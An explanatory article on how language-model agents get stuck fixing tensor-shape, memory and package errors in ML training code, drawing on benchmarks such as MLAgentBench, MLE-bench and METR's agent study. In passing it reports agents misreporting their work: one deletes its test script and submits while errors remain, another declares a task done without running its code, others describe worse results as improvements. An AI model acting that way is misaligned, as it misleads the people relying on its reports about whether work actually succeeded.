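# When AI agents get stuck fixing errors in machine-learning code: tensor shapes, memory and dependencies

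## How an agent meets and fixes errors in training code

A language-model agent can write and run the code that trains another machine-learning model, and that code often crashes. Three kinds of crash are common. A shape mismatch occurs when an operation receives tensors (arrays of numbers) whose dimensions do not fit together. An out-of-memory error stops a run that has used up either the machine's main memory or the memory of the GPU, the processor that does the training arithmetic. A dependency error comes from missing, conflicting or wrongly built software packages rather than from the agent's own code. Some agents find the cause and carry on with the task, while others make one change after another without making progress.

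Here is a short invented run of the second kind. The task is to improve an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The agent opens the training script, widens the second convolution layer from 16 filters to 64, and runs the script. It stops at the next layer:

```
mat1 and mat2 shapes cannot be multiplied (128x1600 and 400x120)
```

The agent halves the batch size (the number of images the network handles at once) from 128 to 64. The same message comes back, with 64 in place of 128. Next, the agent reshapes the data to 400 columns. This clears the error at the layer, but the script stops a few lines later because it now has 256 predictions for 64 labels. The agent then repeats every label four times. Training runs for one pass over the data, but the evaluation step stops on the same mismatch. The agent undoes the last two changes and moves the computation from the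 GPU to the CPU, and the first message returns. Finally, it reinstalls PyTorch, the library that raised the error, and gets the same message.

The agent has now made five patches without asking where the 1,600 comes from. Each of the 64 filters outputs a 5-by-5 grid of numbers, which gives 64 × 25 = 1,600 values, but the next layer is still defined for the 16 × 25 = 400 values of the old design. Changing the 400 to 1,600 in that layer's definition fixes the script.

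The script is real. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) includes the record of a run in which an agent ordered much the same widening. The agent told a second model, which made the edit, to change only the convolution layers. The second model resized the following layer anyway, so the expected crash did not happen.

### Edit, run, read, edit again

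The printed run shows the normal cycle. The agent reads the script, runs it unchanged to get a baseline, triples the learning rate, runs it again, sees that accuracy has dropped to 10% (no better than guessing among ten classes), and tries something else. When a script crashes, the agent usually reads a traceback, which lists the function calls that were active when the error occurred. The traceback ends at the line where execution stopped, which may not be the line with the mistake.

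The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions and the results back into text. In Huang and colleagues' scaffold, the model replies with the name of an action and its arguments, such as "Execute Script" and "train.py". The environment then runs the script and returns whatever it printed. "Agent" here means the model acting in steps this way, and "trajectory" means the full record of the reasoning, actions and outputs in one run.

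The scaffold also controls how much of the run's history the model sees. A long run with long tracebacks exceeds the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at one step. Huang and colleagues' scaffold passes on the most recent steps in full, and one variant adds passages from a log of summaries. If a failed patch is no longer in the context window, the agent may well try it again. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of hallucination in agents, describes agents that repeat the same edits or commands without noticing that they are stuck, and attributes this to poor memory of earlier steps or to a wrong diagnosis.

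Scaffolds also differ in whether they prompt the model for a diagnosis. Huang and colleagues' prompt makes the model begin every reply with a reflection on the last output, including what caused any error and how to debug it. In *DS-STAR* (2025), an agent for data-science tasks, one prompt has the model strip the "unnecessary parts" from the error report. Another gives it the code and the shortened report and tells it to reply with only a revised script. The model may still work out the cause, but because the reply leaves it out, nobody can check the diagnosis afterwards and the next debugging round cannot build on it.

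An agent sees an error only if it runs the code. At the end of the printed run, the agent changed how its script saves the predictions and declared the task finished without running the new version. The new lines would probably have crashed because they call a PyTorch method on data that the library keeps as a NumPy array, which lacks that method.

### Recovery, thrashing and premature abandonment

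Recovery means that the error is gone and the task continues with its purpose intact. In the invented run, the agent would recover by printing the size of the data entering the layer, seeing 1,600 numbers per image, resizing the layer and training the wider network. Putting the convolution back to 16 filters would also have stopped the crash, but it would not have been a recovery, because the point of the edit was to widen the network. Deleting a failing component likewise removes the error message without repairing anything.

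*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction. One agent plants bugs in working machine-learning code, and another tries to repair the code without seeing the original. A repair counts as full only if the code regains at least 99% of the original's score and the main program still executes the modules that held the bugs, so the agent can't bypass them. A language-model judge then compares each bug site with the record of what went wrong there, and must find that the agent fixed the bug rather than masked its symptom. Most of the planted bugs lower the score without crashing the script, so repair rates on this benchmark are weak evidence of how well agents fix crashes, but the standard for a full repair also applies well to crashes.

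Thrashing means repeated patches that neither remove the error nor yield information about its cause. The invented run is one case, and *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes a real one from outside machine learning. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was working on a bug in the astronomy library astropy and saw only the final output of each run. It kept alternating between reasoning and re-running its test, and its patches failed. A second version of the agent had the standard Python debugger, which can pause a program partway and show its variables, but it went through 29 debugger interactions without clear progress. Stepping through code is investigation only if the agent has some idea of what it expects to see.

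A long series of attempts is therefore a poor sign of thrashing. For example, an agent whose run exhausts the GPU's memory might retry with a batch of one image. The run still crashes, so the batch is not what fills the memory. The agent then loads the model without training it, which works, so the weights alone fit. Two more runs narrow the problem down to the optimizer, which updates the weights and stores its own numbers for each of them. Nearly all of these runs fail, but each rules something out, so an agent can spend a dozen steps this way without thrashing.

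The same patch can be useful debugging or thrashing, depending on whether the agent learns from the result. When the agent in the invented run halved the batch size, the shape in the error message changed from 128x1600 to 64x1600. The agent could have inferred that the first number is the batch size and that the problem lies in the second, but it didn't. A reader of the trajectory can tell debugging from thrashing only by what the agent writes and does next, so thrashing is harder to count than crashes.

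Premature abandonment means ending the run or dropping the approach while a workable fix was still within budget. An agent abandons a good idea if it hits the mismatch, notes that the wider network "is not compatible" and goes back to tuning the learning rate with forty actions left, when changing one number would have fixed the error. Sometimes an agent stops because it believes it has succeeded. *MIRAGE-Bench* describes one that took some non-zero rows in its output as proof of a fix, deleted its test script and submitted, even though the errors were still showing.

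A scaffold can also force an agent to give up on a bug. In *MLE-STAR* (2025), an agent for machine-learning engineering, a debugging module rewrites a crashing script until it runs or reaches a fixed number of rounds. If the bug survives, the system continues with the latest version known to run. This limit is a sensible way to prevent endless loops, but it also means the system can drop an idea it has never tested. The system gave up too early if a few more rounds would have fixed the script, but it is usually impossible to tell from a trajectory that ends there.

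### Three benchmarks

Researchers study this behaviour mainly on benchmarks, where many runs share the same tasks and limits.

MLAgentBench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, had 15 tasks in its first version and has 13 in its 2024 version. They include improving a CIFAR-10 classifier, speeding up existing code, and working on recent contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Most tasks come with a working starter script. Huang and colleagues describe the agents as having access to a compute cluster, and they chose experiments that run quickly and cheaply. An agent usually gets 50 actions and five hours, but runs with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, get only 30 actions because of its cost. For most tasks, a run succeeds if its final result beats the starter script's average by more than 10%. Huang and colleagues also read trajectories by hand because they found a language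 model unreliable at judging, for example, whether an agent was stuck on debugging. The example prompt forbids the agent from installing new packages, which rules out the usual fix for a missing dependency.

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) assembled 75 past Kaggle competitions. They estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, not counting training time, while 15 would take more than ten hours. The agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory, 440 GB of main memory and useful Python packages already installed. It gets a description and a dataset but no starter script, and must produce a file of predictions. Chan and colleagues compare that file's score with the leaderboard of the original human contestants and award bronze, silver or gold by Kaggle's rules; in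 a competition with a thousand teams or more, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. The main measure is the share of attempts that earn any medal. A weaker measure is whether the submission is valid, meaning that the grader accepts the file whatever its score. Agents can check validity as often as they like with a tool that returns an error message for a bad file but never a score.

Chan and colleagues ran three scaffolds, and debugging works differently in each. MLAB is the agent from MLAgentBench, which they changed to pass on full error messages so that the agent could debug more effectively. They also reworded its "Final Answer" action to discourage early exits. OpenHands is another general-purpose scaffold, limited to 500 steps. AIDE, built for Kaggle competitions, searches over a tree of candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model for improvements until it runs out of time or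 attempts. An agent in AIDE therefore cannot quit after ten minutes, as agents in the other two sometimes did. AIDE's settings allow up to 20 successive debugging attempts on a broken draft.

RE-Bench sets AI research-engineering tasks and compares agents with human experts. If an agent fails to get past a crash, its score alone doesn't show whether it was poor at debugging or the task was very hard. The experts' results on the same task give some idea of which it was. MLE-bench also has human scores, but they come from contestants who often had weeks or months and chose their own hardware.

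### What a stuck run costs

Each patch in the invented run takes at least two actions, an edit and an execution. Five patches therefore use at least ten actions, which is a fifth of the usual MLAgentBench allowance and a third of GPT-4's. On MLE-bench, time is scarce. The AIDE settings let a single execution run for nine hours, so a script that trains for eight hours and then crashes while saving its predictions has used a third of the attempt's time. In the system that *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes, one trial stuck on a broken package also holds up the rest, because the system tries several experiments per round, waits for all of them to finish and gives all rounds one shared time budget.

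The more serious harm may be a wrong conclusion. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* points out that an experiment can fail because of the training environment, the dependencies or the surrounding harness rather than the model. The final score may not show which happened. If the wider network never ran, or ran and did no better, the agent keeps the same baseline, and its summary could read "wider network: no gain" in either case. In the run that Huang and colleagues print, the wider network did run, and test accuracy rose from 52.53% to 64.31%. An agent stuck on the shape mismatch could have rejected the same idea.

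## Why shape, memory and dependency errors resist quick patches

The cause of a crash may be much earlier in the script than the reported line, in another process on the same machine, or in a package that the agent installed an hour before. An agent that edits the reported line can therefore clear the message without fixing the cause, and the program then stops somewhere else with a different message. This is easy to mistake for progress because the script often gets further than before.

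### Shape mismatches

A small classifier for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, might have two pooling steps that each halve the height and width of the data. The result is 64 grids of 8 by 8 numbers for each image. The network flattens these into one row of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers (the image's features) and passes the row to its last layer, which computes ten class scores. That layer multiplies the row by a 4,096 by 10 table of weights, so it accepts only rows of 4,096 numbers.

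An agent now adds a third pooling step to speed up training. Each grid shrinks to 4 by 4, which leaves 64 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 features per image, and a batch of 128 images stops at the last layer:

```
mat1 and mat2 shapes cannot be multiplied (128x1024 and 4096x10)
```

The message gives both shapes but doesn't show which one is wrong. The agent may have wanted the smaller grids and forgotten to resize the layer, or it may have added the pooling step in the wrong place. The traceback ends at the last layer because the multiplication failed there. The line the agent changed raised no error because pooling an 8-by-8 grid is valid.

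A common quick patch is to reshape the data into rows of 4,096, the width the layer expects, just before it reaches the layer. A reshape rearranges numbers without changing how many there are, so the batch's 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 numbers become 32 rows of 4,096. The layer accepts these and returns 32 predictions, and the script then crashes at the loss function, which has to compare them with 128 labels. No reshape could have worked, because 128 rows of 4,096 would need 524,288 numbers, four times as many as the network produced.

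If the agent patches the new line too, keeping only the first 32 labels, the script runs. But each row contains the features of four different images, and in every row except the first, the label belongs to an image outside those four. Because the network trains on these mismatched pairs, the agent may well conclude that the extra pooling hurts accuracy. The script also runs only if the batch size is divisible by four. With 50 images, the reshape would have to produce 12.5 rows, and PyTorch would raise another error.

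To find the cause, the agent can run one batch and print the shape after each layer. This takes seconds and doesn't need a GPU. A useful diagnosis predicts something the agent can look for. If the new pooling step is to blame, the data should measure 128×64×8×8 before it and 128×64×4×4 after it. If the shapes match, the agent can fix the error by changing the layer's input size from 4,096 to 1,024.

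Even the right fix can lead to a new error. After the agent resizes a layer, weights saved from the old network no longer fit it, so loading them raises another shape mismatch. The agent could have predicted this error from its diagnosis, but knowing that the layer needs 4,096 columns gives no reason to expect 32 predictions. A new error message is weak evidence for or against a fix until the agent has compared it with what it expected.

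Some shape mismatches also depend on the hardware and the data. PyTorch's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes one in recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences. When several GPUs share a batch, each GPU pads its sequences to the length of the longest one it received. If those lengths differ, PyTorch can't combine the results. The same script works on one GPU, so an agent that prints shapes there will find nothing wrong. Giving the padding function the full length in advance fixes the error.

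The traceback can also be misleading when an error occurs on the GPU. PyTorch places GPU operations in a queue, and the Python program continues before the GPU has executed them. According to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017), an error in such an operation surfaces only after the GPU has run it, so the stack trace does not show where the program requested it. (CUDA is Nvidia's system for running general computation on GPUs.) For example, a label of 10 in a network whose classes run from 0 to 9 can cause an error whose traceback ends at a harmless later line, such as the one that prints the loss. An agent that rewrites that line will not fix the error. Setting the environment variable `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` helps locate the fault by making the program wait for each GPU operation to finish. Moving the script to the CPU was useless in the invented run, but it is a sensible test here because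 it also makes the program wait for each operation. The traceback is not misleading in this way for ordinary size mismatches, because PyTorch compares the sizes before it queues the work.

### Wrong shapes that raise no error

PyTorch doesn't always require shapes to match, because a rule called broadcasting lets it stretch one tensor to fit another. According to PyTorch's *Broadcasting semantics*, it compares the two shapes from the last dimension backwards, and the sizes in each pair must be equal, or one of them must be 1 or missing. Adding a column of four numbers (shape 4×1) to a plain list of four (shape 4) therefore gives a 4×4 table, with every number in the column added to every number in the list. Early versions of PyTorch paired the numbers in order and returned a 4×1 column, so the same line of old code can now give a different result without any error.

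Unintended broadcasting does real damage inside a loss function. Suppose a network predicts one quantity per example, and the script computes the mean squared difference by hand from a column of predictions and a list of targets. If the targets are 1, 2, 3 and 4, perfect predictions should give a loss of zero. With broadcasting, the script compares each prediction with all four targets, so perfect predictions give a loss of 2.5. Predicting 2.5 for every example gives a loss of 1.25, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the network towards predicting the average for every example, while the loss falls in a way that looks normal.

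An agent can create this bug while repairing a crash. If the script subtracts 32 targets from 128 predictions, it fails with an error that the sizes must match "at non-singleton dimension" 0, meaning a dimension whose size isn't 1. Reshaping the predictions into a 128×1 column removes the error, but the subtraction now gives a 128×32 table. The loss averages that table into one number, and training continues.

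One check is to assert, just before computing the loss, that predictions and targets have the same shape. Another is to train the network to memorise four examples. The loss should approach zero, but in the broken script above it can't fall below 1.25.

### Running out of GPU memory

A GPU that trains a network has to hold much more than the network's parameters (its adjustable weights). With Adam, a widely used optimizer, it also holds a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction in which to change it, and two running averages that Adam computes from past gradients. In 32-bit training each of these four numbers takes 4 bytes. DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, part of the documentation of a Microsoft training library, lists the same items and arrives at 16 bytes per parameter. On top of this come the activations, intermediate results that the GPU stores for every example in the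 batch until it has computed the gradients. As a rough formula:

```
memory ≈ 16 bytes × parameters
         + batch size × activations per example
         + overhead
```

For a model with 350 million parameters, the first term is 5.6 GB. If each example needs 0.4 GB of activations (an assumed figure), a batch of 64 needs 5.6 + 25.6 = 31.2 GB and crashes on a 24 GB card, the size that MLE-bench provides. A batch of 32 needs 5.6 + 12.8 = 18.4 GB and fits, with some room for overhead. Halving the batch is the right patch here, and the agent can keep the experiment the same by adding up the gradients of two batches of 32 before each update.

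With 1.5 billion parameters, the first term alone is 24 GB. That leaves no memory for activations, so no batch size fits, but the crash produces the same kind of message. According to PyTorch's *Adam*, the version of the optimizer that PyTorch normally picks on a GPU also briefly needs memory for about one more copy of the parameters. For this model, that adds 6 GB and brings the peak to 30 GB.

An agent that keeps halving the batch will still see the crash move to a later point in the script. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a language model of this size needs about 60 GB of activations for 32 examples of roughly a thousand tokens each, or 1.9 GB per example. At a batch size of 32, the script crashes in the forward pass, while computing predictions. At a batch size of one, the activations and gradients both fit. PyTorch creates Adam's running averages only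 at the first update, so the script now completes a forward and backward pass and crashes inside the optimizer. By then it has released the activations, so a smaller batch can't help. The agent is no closer to a working run, even though the later crash looks like progress.

Switching to 16-bit arithmetic shrinks the activations, but the optimizer usually still keeps 32-bit copies. For each parameter, Rajbhandari and colleagues count 2 bytes for the parameter itself, 2 for the gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the parameter and Adam's two averages, which again makes 16. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention. Hugging Face's *Model training anatomy* gives 18 bytes per parameter for this kind of training, or 27 GB for the model above. On either count, this patch fails because it doesn't reduce the memory needed per parameter.

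The formula is better for ruling a model out than for confirming that it will fit. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32 GB card should hold a model with 2 billion parameters, but Rajbhandari and colleagues could train only 1.3 billion with ordinary methods. Activations, temporary buffers and unusable gaps in memory took up the rest. If an agent calculates that a model needs 30 GB on a 24 GB card, it can skip the test run, but it should still expect a crash if the result is 23 GB.

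Whether a patch works for the 1.5-billion-parameter model depends on which part of its memory use the patch changes. Red Hat (2026) separates the parameters that the optimizer trains from those that are only stored in memory, because only the trained ones need gradients and running averages. If the agent trains 1% of the parameters and freezes the rest, the 32-bit model takes 6 GB, and the gradients and running averages add under 0.2 GB. Activations still need memory, but most of the card is now free for them. Freezing parameters is reasonable for adapting a model that already works, but hardly for training one from scratch.

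Rajbhandari and colleagues' method, ZeRO, splits the gradients, the optimizer's running averages and the parameters among several GPUs. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, splitting only the optimizer's data cuts the memory needed on each GPU from 120 GB to 31.4 GB. On one GPU, the model still needs 120 GB because there is nothing to split the data across. An agent that finds ZeRO recommended online and switches it on for a single GPU therefore adds a complicated library without saving GPU memory, unless it also moves some of the data to main memory.

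### What the memory message leaves out

An out-of-memory message shows the request that failed, which is often small and has no special connection with whatever filled the card. The *Pytorch* page of a university computing wiki gives a real example. A program failed to get 50 MiB on a card with 79.25 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB), although 51.24 GiB was free. Its tensors occupied 26.95 GiB, and PyTorch had reserved 27.43 GiB in total.

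The agent can get most of the useful information in such a message from two subtractions. Reserved minus allocated is the memory PyTorch holds for later use, here 0.48 GiB. Total minus free minus reserved is roughly what everything else on the card uses, here 0.58 GiB. Both amounts are small, yet a request for 50 MiB failed with 51 GiB free. A limit on how much of the card the job could use might explain this, but no such limit appears in the message.

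The same message ends with advice to change a setting to reduce fragmentation, but only if reserved memory is far larger than allocated memory. Fragmentation means that the free memory is split into pieces too small for the request. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw it cause crashes with over 30% of the memory still available, in extreme cases with very large models. In the wiki's example, reserved and allocated memory are nearly equal, so the condition isn't met, but the wiki's comment wrongly treats their closeness as the problem. An agent that copies the setting and overlooks the condition wastes a run in the same way. PyTorch's developers recommend the setting only as a last resort, for programs that show many unused fragments.

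Another popular patch is to call `torch.cuda.empty_cache()`, which releases unused reserved memory so that other programs can use it. The call doesn't free memory occupied by tensors, so it doesn't increase the memory available to PyTorch.

Sometimes the script keeps data in memory that it no longer needs. PyTorch records how it computed each loss so that it can calculate the gradients. If a script adds each loss to a running total, the total keeps this history for every batch. In the PyTorch developers' example training loop, the backward pass has already released most of the stored activations, so memory leaks slowly and the crash may come thousands of steps later. They fix this by adding `float(loss)` instead, which is a plain number without a history.

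The leak is much faster in a validation loop, which has no backward pass. The same 350-million-parameter model trains without running out of memory at a batch size of 32. In validation, the first batch of 32 brings memory use to 18.4 GB, and the second needs 12.8 GB more and crashes the script. With batches of 16 the crash comes on the third batch, and with single examples on the 47th, so no batch size gets the script past 46 examples. Adding `float(loss)` instead of `loss` isn't enough at a batch size of 32 either, because the variable `loss` still holds the previous batch's history while the next batch runs. The fix is to run validation inside `torch.no_grad()`, which turns off the recording of that history.

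Logging `torch.cuda.memory_allocated()` every few steps can reveal a leak, which makes the number climb steadily. If the number stays level and then jumps, the likely cause is one unusually long example, since activations also grow with sequence length.

A patch can fail even when its logic is correct. For example, an agent may patch a script to catch an out-of-memory error and retry with a smaller batch. If the retry runs inside the `except` block, Python's exception object still holds a reference to the stack frame where the error was raised, which keeps the old tensors in memory. The smaller batch then fails too, and the agent concludes that it is still too large for the available memory. PyTorch's developers advise setting a flag in the `except` block and retrying after the block ends.

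Another process can also take up GPU memory. When a scaffold stops a run at its time limit, some of its subprocesses may survive and keep their memory. If they hold 8 GB, the batch of 32 that needs 18.4 GB no longer fits on the 24 GB card. A batch of 16 needs only 12 GB, so halving the batch seems to work, and the agent unnecessarily trains with the smaller batch from then on. Running `nvidia-smi` before the script starts shows how much of the card is already in use. It counts PyTorch's unused cache as occupied, so a high figure for a running program doesn't mean its tensors need that much. The remedy is to stop the leftover processes, after checking that they belong to the agent's own earlier run.

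When a script runs out of main memory, Linux may kill the process immediately, so Python can't print a traceback. The log stops, perhaps with the word "Killed", and the exit code is usually 137. If the scaffold passes on only the printed output, the agent has almost no evidence of the cause. It may mistake the failure for a time-out and shorten the training, when the actual problem is that the script loads the whole dataset at once. To find the cause, the agent needs the exit code and a record of the machine's memory use.

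A patch for GPU memory can cause this kind of crash. By DeepSpeed's formulas, moving Adam's data for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to main memory cuts the GPU memory needed, before activations, to about 3 GB, but raises the main memory needed from 9 GB to 36 GB, including a 50% safety margin. On a machine with 32 GB of main memory, the GPU error would disappear, but the process might crash without a traceback.

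### Packages that undo each other

Python programs rely on packages that other people wrote, and each package lists the versions of other packages it requires. Installing software therefore means finding versions of all the packages that meet all these requirements together. pip, Python's standard installer, picks a version of a package, looks up its requirements, and goes back to try another version when two requirements conflict.

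pip's *Dependency Resolution* illustrates a clash with three made-up packages. Version 0.44.1 of coffee needs water at 2.4.2 or later but below 3.0.0. Version 4.3.0 of tea needs water at exactly 2.3.1. If the agent asks for both in one command, pip refuses with the error `ResolutionImpossible` and lists the two requirements. This is a very good error message, because it names the cause.

Agents often install packages one at a time, however, as each import fails. The blogger chris48s points out that pip's search covers only the packages in the current command. He gives the example of installing virtualenv and then, separately, a version of six that virtualenv can't use. pip installs it anyway and prints a warning about the conflict. With coffee and tea, one-at-a-time installation goes like this:

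| Command | Version of water afterwards | coffee's requirement | tea's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install coffee 0.44.1 | 2.6.1 | met | tea not installed |
| Install tea 4.3.0 | 2.3.1 | violated | met |
| Install coffee 0.44.1 again | 2.6.1 | met | violated |
| Install water 2.3.1 | 2.3.1 | violated | met |

Each command succeeds but undoes the previous one. The traceback makes the problem harder to diagnose, because it appears when the script imports `coffee` or calls one of its functions, and it may end deep inside a file that the agent didn't write. It might report that `water` lacks some function, but it doesn't mention `tea`, even though installing `tea` caused the problem.

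The command `pip check` finds the conflict by checking installed packages against one another's requirements. In one example from pip's documentation, the package pyramid needs WebOb 1.3.1 or later, but the environment has 0.8. The agent can then put all the packages into one command and let pip search for a combination. In pip's example with coffee, tea and water, the fix is to stop requiring tea 4.3.0, because tea 4.4.3 allows water 2.6.1, as does coffee. The quick patches all changed coffee or water instead.

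Sometimes no compatible combination of package versions exists. The agent then has to replace one of the conflicting packages or run them as separate programs in separate environments. Searching for a compatible combination can also take a long time. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, the problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that the worst cases become impractically slow as the number of packages grows. pip often has to download a package to read its requirements, and the number of versions it will have to try can't be known in advance. An agent that sees pip fetch one version after another may assume that pip has hung and stop it. Narrowing the range of allowed versions shortens the search, provided the agent narrows it correctly.

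### The wrong Python and the wrong build

A package can install successfully and still be missing when the script runs. Many machines have several copies of Python, each with its own packages, and the `pip` command may belong to a different copy from the `python` command. The agent installs the package, the script fails because it can't find the module, and the agent tries to install it again. This time pip reports that the requirement is already satisfied, because the package is installed for the other Python. Repeating the install doesn't fix the error. According to pip's *User Guide*, `python -m pip install` installs for whichever Python the command names. To find the cause, the agent can print `sys.executable` from inside the failing script, which gives the path of the Python running it.

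Compiled GPU extensions cause another problem because each is built for a particular version of CUDA and often for a particular version of PyTorch. With the wrong version of either, a package containing such an extension may fail on import with an "undefined symbol" error, or run until its first GPU operation and crash there. pip works mainly from package names, version numbers, declared requirements, the Python version and the type of system, and developers don't have to declare the CUDA version. `pip check` can therefore report no problems in an environment where the extension will never load.

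When a CUDA version mismatch breaks a PyTorch extension, the agent should compare the CUDA version PyTorch was built with (`torch.version.cuda`) with the one the extension requires. The version at the top of `nvidia-smi`'s output can mislead, because it is the newest CUDA version the graphics driver supports, not necessarily the one PyTorch uses. The usual wrong patch is to upgrade PyTorch, which may fix one extension but break all the others that depended on the old build.

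By this stage the environment may differ from the one the task started with, and undoing the last edit won't bring it back, because that restores only the file. Even uninstalling tea doesn't help in the example above, because pip leaves water at 2.3.1 and coffee stays broken. Likewise, if a scaffold returns to an earlier version of a script because that version used to run, the script may now crash because the packages it uses have changed. An agent can guard against this by saving the list of installed versions with `pip freeze` before it changes anything, or by trying out new packages in a separate virtual environment that it can delete.

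### How the three errors compare

| | Shape mismatch | Out-of-memory error | Dependency error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cause lies | Usually earlier in the same script | In any part of the script that uses memory, or in another process | In the installed packages, outside the script |
| How long a retry takes | Seconds, with a single batch | Seconds if the first batch crashes, hours if memory leaks slowly | Minutes, or much longer if pip has to search or compile |
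| What a failed patch leaves behind | Nothing once the agent restores the file | Sometimes a process that still holds memory | A changed environment |

Shape errors are the quickest to investigate, and an agent that tries ten patches may lose only a few minutes. The greater danger is a patch that lets the script run but makes its results wrong, as with the discarded labels or the stretched column. Memory errors rarely lead to wrong results in this way, but an agent can easily conclude the wrong thing from one, for instance that a batch of 32 doesn't fit. It also helps to reproduce a late memory crash in a shorter run before patching it, since otherwise each test of a patch may take another few hours.

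An agent can undo a failed fix for a shape error by restoring the file, but each attempt at an installation starts from whatever the previous one left behind. The order of attempts therefore matters with dependency errors, and a command that would have worked at first may fail as the fourth try. After several failed installations, an agent is often better off rebuilding the environment from scratch than looking for another package to change.

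## What readers of benchmark trajectories found

Several research groups have read trajectories by hand to learn why agents fail. Most of the analyses that deal with machine-learning code date from 2023 and 2024 and cover models that have long since been replaced. These analyses still show how an agent gets stuck, but not how often current agents do.

### Shape errors after oversized edits

The first version of MLAgentBench, from October 2023, comes closest to measuring how often debugging fails. Huang and colleagues read all the runs on the CIFAR-10 task and sorted them by what had gone wrong. The errors in the "Debugging" category were mostly mismatched shapes, wrong variable names and bad indentation. Agents built on Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, got stuck debugging in 40% of runs, typically after planning an edit that was too complex. GPT-4 largely avoided this and failed because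 of bad plans instead.

A complex edit is harder to repair because more of its changes can be wrong. If an agent gets each change right 90% of the time, an edit with five changes works only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). When it fails, the agent has five changes to check instead of one. Two of them may be wrong at once, and then the code still crashes after the agent correctly fixes the first. In MLAgentBench, the separate editing model may also add its own mistakes.

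The 40% includes wrong names and indentation, which Python reports much more plainly than shape mismatches, so it is not a rate of shape mismatches alone. It also has almost no bearing on memory or dependency errors, because the starter network has only about 62,000 parameters, whose weights, gradients and optimizer data take up less than 1 MB in total, and the prompt forbids the agent from installing packages.

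The samples were also small. Huang and colleagues ran each Claude 1 agent 25 times and each GPT-4 agent 8 times. If the 40% refers to one agent's 25 runs, it represents 10 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. Some of GPT-4's advantage could be luck, since an agent that gets stuck 40% of the time has an 11% chance of getting stuck at most once in eight runs. GPT-4 was also limited to fewer actions, which gave it less opportunity to get stuck.

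For the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues ran every agent eight times and revised their categories. They dropped "debugging", although an appendix still gives the 40% figure. The new categories are hallucination, bad plans, replies that the scaffold can't parse, prediction files in the wrong format, and improvements too small to count as success. It isn't clear which category would cover a run that ends on an unrepaired shape mismatch. Comparing the two versions therefore can't show whether agents had stopped getting stuck on their own code or whether such runs had moved to another category.

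In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues also scored the agent's files after every step, rather than only at the end. Average test accuracy generally fell as runs went on, except with Claude 3 Opus. This could happen because an agent breaks a working script late in the run and can't repair it, or because its later ideas run without errors but perform worse than its earlier ones. Someone has to read the trajectories to tell which happened.

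### Mistakes that raised no error

Reading the trajectories also reveals mistakes that leave no traceback. In the CIFAR-10 run that Huang and colleagues print, the agent prompts the editing model to add dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. The new lines create dropout layers but don't store them, so the network never uses them. The script runs, and test accuracy is 49.34%, compared with 52.53% for the baseline. In its notes, the agent describes this as "Improved performance but lower accuracy", and it moves on to wider layers. Because the network hadn't changed, the three-point drop was most likely ordinary variation between runs, and the agent rejected dropout without having tested it.

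Another agent worked on a Kaggle contest about Parkinson's disease that is scored by SMAPE, a percentage error where lower is better. The agent reshaped its one-dimensional data to two dimensions and tuned its model, and the score rose from 61.40 to 76.16. It called this an improvement and partly credited the reshape. Huang and colleagues trace the mistake to the task description, from which the agent couldn't tell that lower was better. Judged only by whether it crashed, this run would have counted as a success, since the model ran on the reshaped data and the script finished.

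### Loops and wrong diagnoses

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, published another early study of agent runs under its former name, ARC Evals. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave four agents the same 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Three agents used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude 1.3. The tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to fine-tuning a language model. A human overseer monitored the runs, and a run could end early if the agent got stuck in a repetitive loop. A person then marked the task as complete, partially complete or not complete. The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs.

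One agent got stuck in a loop on more than half of its uncompleted tasks, failing to try new debugging strategies. Kinniment and colleagues don't name this agent, but they briefly describe every uncompleted run, and the third agent in their table seems to fit best. Of its eight uncompleted runs, four are described as involving a loop, and in two more the agent keeps running a script or commands that fail. "More than half" therefore probably means five or six runs.

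Most of the loops had little to do with repairing code. Across all four agents, the descriptions mention a loop in 8 of the 39 uncompleted runs. In four of the eight, the agent was browsing the web, and in a fifth it was trying to contact a hosting company's support desk. Two of the 12 tasks involved machine learning: installing GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on a rented server, and fine-tuning a LLaMA model for longer texts. No agent completed either, and none of the descriptions mentions a crash during training. The problems came earlier, for example when an agent didn't save the key to its server or couldn't get the server to start.

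The study's design probably made loops more common. Kinniment and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely continuation, to make the runs reproducible. At that setting, an agent that sees almost the same history twice will tend to do the same thing twice. They note that small changes in temperature, fine-tuning or scaffolding might affect the loops. Their scaffolds also dropped the earliest actions once the context window was full, which makes repeated patches more likely. Since a loop was a reason to stop a run, nobody knows how many agents would have broken out of one later.

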